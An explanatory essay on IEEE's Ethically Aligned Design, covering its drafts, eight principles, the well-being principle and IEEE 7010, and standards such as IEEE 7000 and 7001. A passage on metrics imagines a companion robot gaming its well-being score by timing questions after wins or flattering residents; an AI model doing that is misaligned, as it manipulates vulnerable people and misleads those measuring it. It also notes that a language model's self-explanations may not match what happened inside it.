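# IEEE's "Ethically Aligned Design" and its principle of prioritising human well-being

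## What is Ethically Aligned Design, and what did it ask for?

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* is voluntary guidance on the ethics of AI and robots, not a technical standard. Volunteers wrote it between 2016 and 2019 in a programme of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body with more than 420,000 members in over 160 countries. The final version, published in 2019 as the First Edition, is subtitled "A Vision for Prioritizing Human Well-being with Autonomous and Intelligent Systems". It is based on eight General Principles and has eleven chapters, most of which set out "issues" with matching "recommendations". It rejects the term "AI" as too vague and instead uses "autonomous and intelligent systems" (A/IS), which covers care robots, driverless cars, diagnostic software and chatbots.

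### The Global Initiative

IEEE also publishes technical standards through the IEEE Standards Association. The roboticist Alan Winfield (2016) welcomed the association's work on ethics in a blog post also titled *Ethically Aligned Design*. He wrote that most earlier efforts in robot ethics had been national, whereas the association had produced standards used worldwide, such as Wi-Fi.

The association's programme, the IEEE Global Initiative, began in April 2016, according to *IEEE Working Group P7003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias*, a notice from the British research institute Horizon. Its first mission was to see that every technologist is "educated, trained, and empowered to prioritize ethical considerations". A year later, the mission said "stakeholder" instead of "technologist", and the definition now included governments. The First Edition credits much of the original push to Eileen Lach,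 then IEEE's general counsel, who was convinced that the need was pressing. Konstantinos Karachalios, managing director of the Standards Association, gave another motive when IEEE announced the first draft, saying that practical advice from fellow engineers would help people "move beyond the fears associated with these technologies". The Initiative also had an institutional purpose, since it belonged to Industry Connections, a scheme for incubating ideas for new standards. By the end of 2016, IEEE had approved three standards projects that grew out of the Initiative.

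Raja Chatila chaired the Initiative. He is a past president of IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society, according to the society's *Now Available! Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition!* Kay Firth-Butterfield was vice chair and, at the time of the second draft, also co-chaired the committees on law, policy and economics. John C. Havens was executive director. Winfield doubted that the first draft would have appeared without Havens's energy.

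### Two drafts and a First Edition

IEEE published version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* on 13 December 2016 as a request for comments. More than a hundred people had worked on it in eight committees, mostly by telephone. Winfield, who co-chaired the committee on General Principles, estimated that 40% of the participants were women, and said that they included philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and diplomats as well as engineers. The committees had not reached final agreement, so they called their proposals "candidate recommendations".

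Readers sent over 200 pages of comments. Many found the draft too "Western", and the Initiative agreed, because most of its first hundred members came from North America and the European Union. According to IEEE's *Executive Summary* of Version 2, the Initiative responded by recruiting members from China, Japan, Korea, Brazil, Mexico, Russia, Iran, Thailand and Israel, among other countries. It also started a glossary, because readers had asked for consistent terms, and added a committee on classical ethics, whose chapter covers Buddhist, Ubuntu and Shinto traditions.

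Version 2 followed in December 2017 and dropped "artificial intelligence" from the title. IEEE reported that the Initiative had thirteen committees and more than 250 contributors by then. The draft drew over 300 pages of feedback, and the Initiative posted the submissions as it received them.

The First Edition dropped the word "candidate." In 2017, the plan was for committees to vote on each proposal. IEEE then reviewed the chapters for maturity, for consistency with one another and with its own policy statements, and for neutrality in areas where IEEE might later become active. GlobalSpec, a site that sells standards, lists the resulting edition, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), at 294 pages.

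Sources disagree about the release date, but the evidence favours 25 March 2019. CSER's *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, bears that date and reports that IEEE launched the text "today". Several of the centre's researchers had contributed to the text, so the centre was well placed to know. Horizon had given the same date in advance, and IEEE's *News & Events* page lists the launch under March. The catalogue entry for IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) gives 31 March, perhaps the date it was catalogued. NSPE's *IEEE Releases Ethics Guide in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Design* (2019), from a society of American engineers, puts the release in April. GlobalSpec gives 1 January 2019, which looks like a default used when only the year is known.

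Sources disagree on how many people wrote "Ethically Aligned Design". The Standards Association's Board of Governors spoke of more than a thousand experts, the First Edition's opening chapter gives "hundreds", and CSER gives "thousands". At the end of 2017 the Initiative counted 250 members and another 400 people in the related standards groups. The larger totals therefore probably include people who worked on standards or sent in comments but did not draft chapters.

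### The chapters left out

The First Edition has no chapters on three subjects that had sections in Version 2: autonomous weapons, extended reality (virtual and augmented reality, which the 2017 draft called "mixed reality"), and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability or beyond. It thanks the three committees and explains that their chapters could not be included "for timing reasons". Once a chapter had passed review, IEEE might add it to *Ethically Aligned Design* or publish it elsewhere.

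The 2019 edition omits important work on weapons and AGI, though its General Principles apply to A/IS of every type. In Version 1, Peter Asaro's weapons committee called for meaningful human control and for audit trails to ensure accountability. For Version 2, according to the outline in Explore AI Ethics' *Ethically Aligned Design* (2017), it proposed that states consider a legal review under the Geneva Conventions whenever an upgrade adds automated targeting or firing to an existing weapon. Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah's committee on AGI warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems grow more capable, and that engineers may find it hard to retrofit safety. The Version 2 summary added that some AGI-level designs probably cannot be aligned with human interests at all. The only reason on record for the omissions is timing, though IEEE's wish for neutrality may also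 have played a part, at least for weapons.

The extended reality chapter does seem to have come out later. IEEE says its subsequent programme on the ethics of extended reality continues the work "outlined in the Extended Reality chapter of Ethically Aligned Design", and IEEE's *Extended Reality (XR) Ethics and Diversity, Inclusion, Accessibility* (2022) builds on the same chapter. House of Beautiful Business' *Extended Reality (XR) Ethics*, a reading list from an event held with IEEE, lists the chapter as a separate item. For weapons and AGI, the texts certain to be available are the 2016 and 2017 drafts.

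### From four principles to eight

The list of principles doubled between the first draft and the final text.

| Version 1 (2016) | Version 2 (2017) | First Edition (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Human benefit | Human rights | 1. Human rights |
| – | Well-being | 2. Well-being |
| – | – | 3. Data agency |
| – | – | 4. Effectiveness |
| Transparency | Transparency | 5. Transparency |
| Responsibility | Accountability | 6. Accountability |
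| Education and awareness | Awareness of misuse | 7. Awareness of misuse |
| – | – | 8. Competence |

Well-being was in the subtitle from the start, and the summary of Version 1 described it as "our metric for progress in the algorithmic age". It became a principle only in Version 2, the draft that also introduced a Well-being Committee with Havens as one of its two chairs. In 2017 the aim was to prioritise well-being metrics in design and use. The 2019 wording was stronger: creators "shall adopt increased human well-being as a primary success criterion for development".

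The First Edition bases its principles on three broad "pillars". *Universal human values* means that systems should respect human rights, raise well-being, protect the environment and serve everyone, not one company or nation. *Political self-determination and data agency* ties democracy to people's control over the data that represent them. *Technical dependability* means that systems reliably and safely do what their makers built them to do, and that others can check this. A chart links each principle to at least one pillar, but only data agency, transparency and accountability to all three.

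"Ethically Aligned Design" phrases its principles as commands and addresses them to different groups. "Creators" design and make a system, "operators" run it, and several of the recommendations are really for governments.

On human rights, the General Principles Committee concedes that coding them directly into a system "may be difficult or impossible". It recommends instead that regulators and standards bodies oversee how people use A/IS, and that someone work out how to translate legal duties into technical requirements. It also says that A/IS should always be subordinate to human judgement and control, and that for the foreseeable future they should not have rights equal to human rights. On well-being, it recommends that every design treat well-being as an outcome and use the best widely accepted measures of it.

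Ethically Aligned Design calls for data agency in response to problems with consent. According to the committee, people face so many long privacy notices that most click "accept" out of "consent fatigue", and even those who do consent cannot tell what will happen to their data. The document says companies and governments should "immediately" explore, test and implement tools that let each person appoint a software agent, which would weigh every request for data and grant or refuse it for a stated purpose. The committee wants more than stricter privacy law because it thinks limits on misuse leave people without any control of their own.

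Under the effectiveness principle, creators should define valid measures of how well a system meets its objectives, make the results easy for users, safety certifiers and regulators to obtain, and explain how to interpret them. Results based on samples should account for sampling error, for instance with confidence intervals. Creators should also design systems so that results can be combined across installations. For example, a maker of driverless cars would report on both the single car and the whole fleet. Operators should follow the measurement guidance as far as their circumstances warrant.

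The principle of awareness of misuse requires creators to guard against "all potential misuses", which no engineer could promise to do. The milder recommendation is that creators learn how A/IS can be misused and design them to minimise the opportunities. The committee cites hacked driverless cars and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began to mimic deliberately offensive users. It also wants public education, including workshops by police officers on the safe use of A/IS, like the safety talks they already give in schools.

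The principle of competence covers the people who operate autonomous and intelligent systems (A/IS). Ethically Aligned Design is concerned that operators will become less likely and less able to question automated decisions as these become routine. It therefore asks creators to state what knowledge a system requires and to build in protection against unskilled use, such as warnings, reduced functions for novices, or a shut-down when conditions become risky. It also asks organisations that run A/IS to write down who may operate them, with what training, and when the operator might need to overrule the machine.

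### Transparency: can the basis of a decision always be found?

The fifth principle is one sentence: "The basis of a particular A/IS decision should always be discoverable." The committee calls a system transparent if people can find out how and why it made a particular decision or, in the case of a robot, why it acted as it did. It does not expect everyone to need the same information, and it separates five groups:

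- users, who need to know what the system is doing and why;
- creators, including those who validate and certify, who need its processes and input data;
- accident investigators;
- lawyers, judges and others in the legal process, who need evidence;
- the public, whose confidence depends on some openness.

Ethically Aligned Design describes three mechanisms that could make machines more transparent, all dating from Version 1. A care robot or domestic robot could have a "why-did-you-do-that button" that makes it explain its last action. A certification agency would see the algorithms and the record of how the makers verified them. The machine would also keep a secure log of its sensor readings and internal states for accident investigators, like an aircraft's flight recorder. The committee warns that transparency may take a significant share of a project's development resources.

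These mechanisms provide different kinds of information. Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist. A good log can show that the camera picked up the cyclist two seconds before impact, but the software labelled the shape as a shadow, so the car did not brake. That is often enough to assign fault or order a repair, but it does not show why the software mistook the cyclist for a shadow. Engineers can look up the rule if they wrote it by hand, but if the software learned from millions of images, the answer is spread across a very large set of numbers, none of which means "shadow".

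The committee acknowledged the difficulty, writing that where a system works in a non-deterministic way, the task "may defy simple explanation". Version 1 does not have this sentence. The principle can still be defended, since an expert with time and the right tools may be able to discover a basis that is hard to explain simply. It is harder to defend against a passage under competence, where the committee observes that systems based on machine learning might not leave a clear record of the steps that led to their current state, and that operators who do have such records may be unable to decipher them. Without a clear record, no one can ensure that the basis is "always" discoverable. In the summary of Version 2, the committee had been more careful on a related point, writing that overseers of government systems should have access to the logic and rules inside them "if possible".

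The button is less reliable on a learned system than on a robot that follows written rules, where it can report the rule that was applied. A learned system's explanation is another output, which may be fluent but wrong. When a language model is asked why it gave an answer, it generates the explanation by the same process that produced the answer, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what happened inside the model. Ethically Aligned Design proposed no way to check whether an explanation is true.

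Taken literally, the principle requires more than the committee believed some systems could provide. Ethically Aligned Design recommends new standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency", so that an assessor can say how transparent a system is. IEEE 7001 is the standard that followed. Engineers can meet this demand by keeping logs, documenting tests and opening the design to certifiers, even when they cannot fully explain a system's decisions. The recommendations do not include a rule against using systems in safety-critical work when their decisions can't be traced.

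### Accountability: from why to who

The sixth principle is stricter still. In the summary list, A/IS must provide "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made"; the heading of the principle's own section omits "all". Under either version, a discoverable basis is not enough, because the system must supply the reason itself and the reason must have only one possible reading. Yet none of the four recommendations under this heading concerns rationales; they cover law, culture, new norms and record-keeping.

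Version 1 helps to explain the mismatch. In 2016 the committee wanted manufacturers to be able to prove, at the level of the program, why a system operates as it does. By 2019 the explanatory text had replaced that requirement with the more modest aim that it should be possible, if necessary, to divide the blame among designers, manufacturers and operators. The headline was still about why a system decided as it did, but the rest of the principle was now about who must answer for the decision.

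The first recommendation is that legislatures and courts clarify liability, where possible, before anyone develops or deploys a system, so that manufacturers and users know their rights and obligations. Version 1 had recommended this only "during" development and deployment. Ethically Aligned Design also recommends that designers consider the cultural norms of their users. Where a technology is too new for norms to exist, creators should develop them with insurers, investors, police, lawyers, civil society and users, and these norms may eventually become law.

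The fourth recommendation, the most concrete, is a registration system that would make it "always possible" to identify who is legally responsible for a given A/IS. Creators and operators would register its intended use, training data and training environment, sensors and other data sources, algorithms, process graphs, model features, user interfaces, and outputs or moving parts. They would also register its optimisation goals, loss functions and reward functions, the formulas that define what counts as success while a system is learning.

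That last entry deserves particular attention. If a video service trained its recommendation system to maximise minutes watched, the register would show this, and no one would have to decode the model to find out. "Always" is reasonable here because a company knows who built its system, what data went into it and what target it set, even when it cannot explain a single output.

The register faces legal and commercial obstacles. The committee does not say who should keep it, who may read it, how to treat trade secrets, or what happens to a firm that leaves its entry blank. Unless a legislature settles these questions, the register is only a list of fields that a conscientious company could fill in voluntarily.

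## What does it mean to make human well-being a measure of success?

The First Edition's second principle makes increased well-being "a primary success criterion", one among several, so a product may still have to make money and do its job. It is less clear how much weight well-being should have relative to those other aims. IEEE's Well-being Committee, which wrote the chapter on the subject, warns of irreversible harm if creators give psychological, social and environmental factors a lower priority than financial ones, which implies that these factors rank equally. Yet the same chapter describes well-being measures inside a trained system as "auxiliary objectives", which suggests a lower rank.

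### Why legal, profitable and safe is not enough

The case for the principle starts with what companies fail to measure. The General Principles Committee argues that a product can be legal, profitable and safe without doing people any good. It can even harm their mental health, autonomy or sense of themselves, although its makers meant well. For example, viewers of a video service built to maximise minutes watched might lose an hour of sleep a night. The service would break no law, and its accounts would show higher revenue but not the lost sleep. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's economic output, might also rise.

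The Well-being Committee points out that forced labour can also add to a country's GDP, and cites an International Labour Organization estimate that about 21 million people were in forced labour in 2012. It takes the general lesson from a 2009 report to the French president, known as the Stiglitz report after the economist Joseph Stiglitz: "What we measure affects what we do". The lesson applies to benefits as well as harms. Discussion of driverless cars mostly concerns the lives they could save, and the committee thinks creators are overlooking the potential for lower emissions, more green space and better commutes.

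Laura Musikanski, Havens's co-chair on the committee, argues more sharply in *A Short Review of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)* (2020) that a manufacturer's wish to avoid harm is "immaterial" when the company optimises its product for sales and profit in an economy that ignores well-being. If that is right, new measures will change little unless managers and investors reward people for doing better on them. The committee partly concedes this, since it expects companies to remain under pressure for quarterly results. It responds with a business case, arguing that attention to well-being can strengthen a brand, save money and keep a product from failing in the market. That is plausible for some products, but the committee's main example is hypothetical.

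### What counts as well-being

The First Edition defines well-being as an evaluation of a person's general quality of life and the state of external circumstances. It covers the personal, social and environmental factors that improve human life or that life depends on. The committee keeps it separate from moral and legal evaluation, so finding that people are doing well does not show that anyone has treated them rightly.

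The definition combines two traditions. The first measures subjective well-being by asking people how they feel and how satisfied they are with their lives. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, issued guidelines on such measurement in 2013. The second is the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which looks at what people are actually able to do and be. The two can give different results. A care-home resident who has got used to never going out may report high satisfaction, while a capability measure would count the lost freedom to go out.

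The committee lists ten areas of life: community, culture, economy, education, environment, government, human settlements (such as housing, food and transport), physical health, psychological health and work. It sorts the available indicators into four kinds.

| Kind of indicator | What it draws on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | People's own answers about their feelings and lives | European Social Survey |
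| Objective | Conditions such as income, health, crime and housing | Indicators for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals |
| Composite | Several measures combined into one | Human Development Index |
| Social media | Mood inferred from public posts | Hedonometer |

The committee considers the science mature enough to measure well-being reliably, though it notes that the popular short questionnaires on life satisfaction leave out parts of well-being. A bigger difficulty for engineers is that most of these examples describe countries or regions, so a fall in the Human Development Index can't show that one company's chatbot is bad for its users.

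### From definition to design

Under the committee's procedure, creators describe the system, its intended users, and its typical, possible and unacceptable uses before anyone builds it. They then consult people inside and outside the organisation, including groups the system might affect unintentionally, and choose well-being indicators with them. They measure the intended users' well-being beforehand, project the likely effects, and measure again once the system is in use. A named person, such as a well-being officer or ombudsman, can take charge of this work. If the results show that the technology reduces well-being "as defined by affected populations", creators should be ready to "significantly modify, or even roll back" the product.

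That last phrase gives those populations considerable influence, but the committee acknowledges that consultation can go wrong. Educated or powerful participants may dominate. Engineers may claim the technical questions for themselves and leave only the "social" ones open. Organisers may bar a subject from discussion, or exclude activists because they already hold a position. The committee recommends trained facilitators, allies who can help weaker participants be heard, and conveners whom all sides trust. These measures take time and money, and the committee does not say in this chapter how much a small firm should spend.

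A second proposal is to put well-being into the system itself. Creators could turn indicators into auxiliary objectives, which the system pursues during training alongside its main task. The committee's example is a teaching tool that optimises for learning and also for pupils' social and emotional development. In the simplest version, the system maximises one score:

score = learning + *w* × well-being

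Here *w* is a weight that the designers choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one version of the tool raises test results by 10 points and lowers well-being by 4, while another raises results by 8 and leaves well-being unchanged. If *w* is 0.25, the first version scores higher, 9 to 8. If *w* is 1, it scores lower, 6 to 8. The versions tie when *w* is 0.5. The whole ethical question is now how to choose *w*, and the committee says only that established engineering methods exist for weighting and combining objectives.

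### IEEE 7010-2020

The First Edition anticipated a standard, then in preparation as P7010, that would supply a "well-being metric" and a framework for testing whether systems adhered to it. IEEE published a milder document, IEEE 7010-2020, which is a recommended practice for *assessing the impact* of A/IS on human well-being. It recommends steps for organisations to take, whereas a full standard would require them.

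Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, describe the contents. All four authors, Musikanski and Havens among them, belonged to the working group, so their account is well informed but not independent. The core is a well-being impact assessment with five activities:

1. The organisation asks itself what the system is, what need it meets, who will use it (including people it was not meant for), who else it may affect, and how likely good and bad effects are. It then puts similar questions to users and others through interviews or focus groups.
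2. It builds a dashboard of indicators. For each one it records the source, the reason for choosing it, the area of life it belongs to and any changes made to it.
3. It plans and collects data: a baseline first, then repeated measurements, both from the people affected and from a statistically similar population.
4. It analyses the data and improves the system.
5. It repeats the process for as long as the system is in use, and refines the assessment as it learns.

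The indicators fall into twelve domains. These are essentially the chapter's ten areas, except that feelings and satisfaction with life, which were parts of psychological health, are now separate domains. The definition of well-being changed more. The First Edition started from the individual, while the new definition is the "flourishing of individuals, communities and populations" within a thriving natural environment.

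Schiff and colleagues expect five benefits: awareness of well-being within the organisation, evidence in place of guesswork, the staff and processes to act on it, better risk management, and improved well-being. They add that following a voluntary standard can show good faith and reduce a company's liability. These were predictions in 2020, as the standard was new and they say no case studies of its use existed.

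### A companion robot, step by step

The First Edition gives the example of a companion robot for older people in assisted living. A company that knows nothing about well-being metrics rushes the robot to market ahead of its competitors and ends up making residents lonelier and more helpless. The committee doesn't develop the example further, but it shows well how an assessment under IEEE 7010 could work. The details and numbers below are invented.

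The maker first describes the robot, which chats, plays games and reminds people to take their medicine. The intended users are residents, but people with dementia will use it too, and may not be able to consent to a machine that records their moods. The robot also affects care staff and relatives. In interviews, several residents say they like the robot but worry that the home will send staff round less often.

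Because of that worry, the maker chooses satisfaction with life, loneliness, and hours a week spent with other people for the dashboard. It could also borrow from *Designing for flourishing* (2025), which proposes measuring older adults' well-being with an existing questionnaire, the PERMA-Profiler, before they use a social robot, and then adapting the questions to the interaction. For example, "In general, how often do you feel joyful?" becomes a question about joy during the game with the robot. The adapted question helps designers improve the game, but it is a poor guide to the rest of the resident's week, since someone can enjoy every game and still see fewer people.

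The maker then measures residents' well-being in a home that gets the robots and in a similar home that does not, and measures it again after six months.

| Illustrative indicator | Home with robots | Home without | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life (0–10) | 6.0 → 6.5 | 6.1 → 6.1 | +0.5 |
| Loneliness (0–10, higher is worse) | 4.0 → 4.8 | 4.1 → 4.3 | +0.6 |
| Hours a week with other people | 14 → 10 | 14 → 13 | −3 |

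Without the second home, the maker would blame the robot for the whole 0.8-point rise in loneliness, although loneliness rose by 0.2 where there were no robots. With only two homes, the remaining 0.6 could still have another cause, such as a popular nurse leaving. Studying more homes, and choosing at random which ones get robots, would make the result more reliable.

The commercial figures might look excellent throughout, because lonely residents may talk to the robot more, raising hours of use as the problem gets worse. Suppose the maker looks into the lost contact and finds that managers have cut morning visits because the robot now gives the reminders. The maker could have the robot arrange calls with relatives and bring residents together for games, and could ask homes to keep up their visits. It would then measure residents' well-being again. If residents said they were still worse off,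 the First Edition would call for the maker to consider withdrawing the robot.

The invented results are also mixed, since both satisfaction and loneliness rose. The First Edition describes a real case of this kind, in which a team working to improve the lives of wheelchair users offered them a smart wheelchair. Some were delighted to be more mobile. Others felt that they would lose social contact, presumably because a person who needs a push also gets company, and that they would be worse off overall. The committee concludes that creators should not automatically adopt a change just because it improves one indicator or benefits one group.

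An average would have hidden the disagreement, because if half the users gain two points and half lose two, the mean change is zero. In this case the easy solution is to let each person choose, but that may not be possible when a city or an employer imposes a system on everyone.

### Objections and replies

The committee endorses no specific indicator or method, arguing that measures suited to rich countries may not suit poorer ones and that needs differ by sex, ethnicity and disability. This reasoning is fair, but without a specified indicator, a company can choose whichever one makes its product look good. The maker of the companion robot could report life satisfaction and leave out loneliness. IEEE 7010 makes this harder by steering organisations towards validated indicators and having them record their reasons, and consultation should also help. Even so, buyers will not be able to compare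 results from two makers that choose different indicators.

The lack of any rule for trade-offs is more serious. The committee offers deliberation for resolving conflicts between groups, but this may not end in agreement. For conflicts with profit, it offers the business case, which doesn't help when the harmful version of a product earns more. IEEE 7010 also doesn't specify everything an organisation should do about bad results. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) presents the standard as a model but describes guidance as the most challenging issue. It says that there is no one-to-one mapping from impacts to fixes, and that a complete mapping is probably not feasible. It suggests separate guidance for particular sectors and types of system. That would help engineers find remedies, but somebody would still have to decide whose loss is acceptable.

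Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues admit that it is hard to attribute a change in well-being to a particular product, but argue that this is a reason to refine assessments rather than abandon them. To address the problem, Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, borrow methods from the evaluation of public policy. A company could give a new recommendation system to a random group of users and compare them with the rest, or launch it in one of two similar regions and compare the two.

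This works well for the companion robot but badly for a social network that most of a country already uses. People who stay off the network still live among those who use it, so no comparison group escapes its influence on elections or public debate. Havrda and Rakova name the erosion of democracy by online echo chambers as a case where the causal links are unclear, and leave society-wide effects to future research. Measuring before and after is even less useful for the last item on the First Edition's list of impacts to consider, "existential risk and super intelligence", because such a catastrophe might leave nobody to survey.

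People and machines can also game a measure once it becomes a target. Havrda and Rakova accept that metrics "inherently lead to gaming", so they want indicators to be only one tool among several, and want people to review regularly which ones still fit. The risk is greatest where creators train a system on the indicator. A companion robot rewarded for joyful answers could learn to ask its question just after a resident has won a game, or to flatter residents into a high score. Using several indicators makes this harder. A sensible precaution would be to judge the robot by a measure not used in its training, such as a survey run by someone other than the maker.

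The committee itself raises the most serious objection, that governments can invoke well-being to excuse abuses. Its examples are ethnic cleansing in the name of a nation's culture, which is one of the committee's ten areas, and imprisoning journalists for the sake of stability. It replies that human rights are "the floor, and not the ceiling". This is the chapter's only clear rule of priority, and it is a good one because it means that no gain in average satisfaction can justify violating someone's rights.

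IEEE 7010 is slightly less clear on this point. It is presented as embracing human rights, but it assesses them through indicators within the domain of government. An organisation could then treat a violation as one poor score among good ones. To keep human rights as a minimum requirement, as the First Edition does, an organisation would have to check for violations first and look at the other indicators only if it found none.

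### Has any developer used it?

As of 2026, no developer is known to have published the results of an IEEE 7010 assessment of a real product. The worked examples are all hypothetical or illustrative. Schiff and colleagues discuss driverless cars and healthcare robots, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues sketch how an assessment could guide the use of AI in restoring forests, and Havrda and Rakova imagine a "Company X" with an AI assistant for parents. Companies may have used the standard privately, since it lets them decide what to report. But without a published case, outsiders can't tell whether an assessment has ever changed a design or made anyone better off.

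IEEE (2020) lists the standard as active and offers the text free of charge. Its board approved the standard on 5 March 2020, and it was published on 1 May. The standard's working group has no current projects, but IEEE retires standards that go ten years without revision, so this one will need to be revised by about 2030 to stay active.

IEEE's follow-up, *Recommended Practice for Environmental Social Governance (ESG) and Social Development Goal (SDG)* (P7010.1), has been slow. It is meant to help companies apply IEEE 7010 to their social and environmental targets, and will point to well-recognised indicators without setting its own metrics. IEEE approved the project in November 2021. According to committee minutes from June 2025, published by IEEE (2025), the work was late because of a key contributor's family circumstances. The group had asked for two more years and expected to finish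 the draft by the end of 2025 and hold a ballot in 2026. IEEE (2025) put the extension up for approval that September, and its *PARs Under Development* still included the project in mid-2026.

The June minutes also record that a member was looking for examples of pilots or adoption of the committee's standards, "particularly sociotechnical standards", for a white paper. The request suggests that such examples are hard to find even inside IEEE, though it was not about IEEE 7010 alone, which belongs to a different committee.

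IEEE has a group to help put the standard into practice, as Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues had recommended. IEEE renamed the group from the Well-being Initiative to the Flourishing Initiative in June 2025 (IEEE, 2025) and renewed it a year later. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, IEEE promises guides, recommended indicators, workshops and pilot projects, but gives no pilot results so far.

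## Which standards and certificates came out of it, and are they used?

At least nine of the fourteen standards projects listed in the First Edition have led to a published IEEE document. IEEE also certifies products under a programme called CertifAIEd, which grew out of the Global Initiative. Few uses of either are publicly documented, and most of those are in Austria.

### How a recommendation becomes a standard

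Before a recommendation in *Ethically Aligned Design* could become a standard, someone had to write a project authorisation request, which sets out the proposed standard's scope and purpose, and find a society within IEEE to sponsor it. The Vehicular Technology Society, for example, sponsored the project on transparency. Once IEEE's Standards Board approves a request, the project gets its "P" number and volunteers form a working group to write a draft.

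The draft then goes to a ballot. At least 75% of the balloting group must return a vote, and at least 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. The working group has to respond to the comments submitted with the votes, and it often revises the draft and holds another ballot. Finally, the Standards Board approves the text and IEEE publishes it.

Developing a standard can take a long time. According to IEEE (2026), the project on machine-readable privacy terms was authorised in December 2017, but the board approved the standard only in November 2025, and it came out on 20 January 2026. It is named IEEE 7012-2025 because the year in a standard's name is the year of approval.

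### The fourteen projects of 2019

The First Edition credits eight of the fourteen projects to its own committees, four of them to the committee on personal data. IEEE names only a sponsoring society for the other six, but some of these are still closely connected to *Ethically Aligned Design*. For example, Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* links the start of the bias project to the document's release.

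| Project | Subject | First Edition committee credited | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P7000 | Ethical concerns during system design | Research and design methods | Published: IEEE 7000-2021 |
| P7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | General Principles | Published: IEEE 7001-2021 |
| P7002 | Data privacy process | Personal data | Published: IEEE 7002-2022 |
| P7003 | Algorithmic bias | – | Published: IEEE 7003-2024 |
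| P7004 | Data on children and students | Personal data | No published standard known |
| P7005 | Employers' handling of data | Personal data | Published: IEEE 7005-2021 |
| P7006 | AI agents for personal data | Personal data | No published standard known |
| P7007 | Formal vocabulary for ethical robotics | – | Published: IEEE 7007-2021 |
| P7008 | Nudging by robots and other systems | Affective computing | No published standard known |
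| P7009 | Fail-safe design | – | Published: IEEE 7009-2024 |
| P7010 | Well-being | Well-being | Published: IEEE 7010-2020 |
| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | – | In development (July 2026) |
| P7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | – | Published: IEEE 7012-2025 |
| P7013 | Automated facial analysis | – | No published standard known |

P7013 has probably lapsed. In July 2026, the IEEE committee on the social implications of technology, whose parent society had sponsored the project, listed it under neither current projects nor published standards. The bias project seems to have been restarted, since IEEE (2025) dates its authorisation to September 2023 but the First Edition had already listed it in 2019. IEEE published the resulting standard in January 2025, after what Horizon calls a seven-year journey.

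The most telling gap is P7006, which corresponds to the First Edition's urgent call for personal software agents. IEEE 7012 partly fills it, although no First Edition committee is credited with that standard.

Under IEEE 7012, the individual proposes the privacy terms. Suppose someone visits a news site. Her browser points to an agreement that forbids the site to track her elsewhere. The agreement is chosen from a list of standard ones kept by a neutral, non-business organisation. If the site accepts, both sides sign electronically and keep matching records, which she can use later in a dispute. She no longer has to read a different privacy notice on every site. But the standard doesn't cover negotiating the terms, and a site can decline them.

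### IEEE 7000: from a value to a requirement

IEEE 7000-2021 sets out a process for finding the values that a system affects and turning them into requirements that engineers can build and test. IEEE approved it in June 2021 and published it that September. WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* describes a five-year project led by its professor Sarah Spiekermann, while the IEEE record names A. Hessami as chair of the working group. Austrian organisations mostly follow Spiekermann's practical version of the process, "value-based engineering".

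The companion robot for older people from the previous section shows how it works. The details are again invented.

1. The maker writes a concept of operations, which describes who will use the robot, where, and which other companies are involved. One of them is a cloud service that turns residents' speech into text.
2. It asks residents, relatives and care staff what good or harm the robot could do, how it might affect people's character over time, and which duties it might lead someone to breach. These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. One resident says she would stop talking about her health if her son could listen to the recordings.
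3. The team groups her remark with similar ones under "privacy". Managers and stakeholders then rank the values, and privacy comes near the top.
4. The team writes an ethical value requirement: residents must be able to talk to the robot without anyone else hearing the conversation later.
5. It analyses what could prevent this. The cloud service might keep recordings, so one system requirement is that the robot processes speech on board and deletes the audio within 60 seconds. A software fault might leave the microphone on, so another is a physical switch that cuts its power.
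6. Engineers test both features and record the results next to the requirements.

The chain of records is the useful part. If an engineer two years later wants to keep the audio to improve speech recognition, she can trace the 60-second rule back through the risk analysis to the resident's remark and see whose interests the change would affect. Without the records, the rule might look arbitrary.

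The process can't guarantee a good decision, though. A maker could consult everyone, rank privacy low and document the ranking carefully. Value-based engineering tries to prevent this by asking organisations to be willing to abandon projects whose ethical problems they can't solve. The condition is sensible, but it depends on managers being prepared to lose money.

In November 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also published the standard as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Their joint committee on information technology adopted it by a fast-track procedure under an agreement between ISO and IEEE, according to the foreword reproduced by IEEE (2021). The ISO edition carries IEEE's 2021 copyright notice. Adoption gave the process wider international standing, but it was not evidence that anyone was using it.

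### IEEE 7001: levels of transparency

The First Edition called for standards with testable levels of transparency, and IEEE 7001-2021 provides them. Winfield chaired its working group. The standard defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The levels for users are the easiest to picture, and the companion robot serves here as an invented example.

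| Level | What the user gets | On the companion robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information on how the system works, with example situations | A large-print guide showing when the robot gives reminders |
| 2 | Interactive training | A practice session with a pretend medicine reminder |
| 3 | On request, an explanation of what the system has just done | The robot explains that it spoke because the pill box was still closed at 8 a.m. |
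| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation | The robot explains whom it would call if the resident fell |
| 5 | Continuous explanation, adapted to the user | Fuller explanations in the first weeks, shorter ones later |

Level 3 is essentially the "why-did-you-do-that button" from Version 1, which now has a place on a scale.

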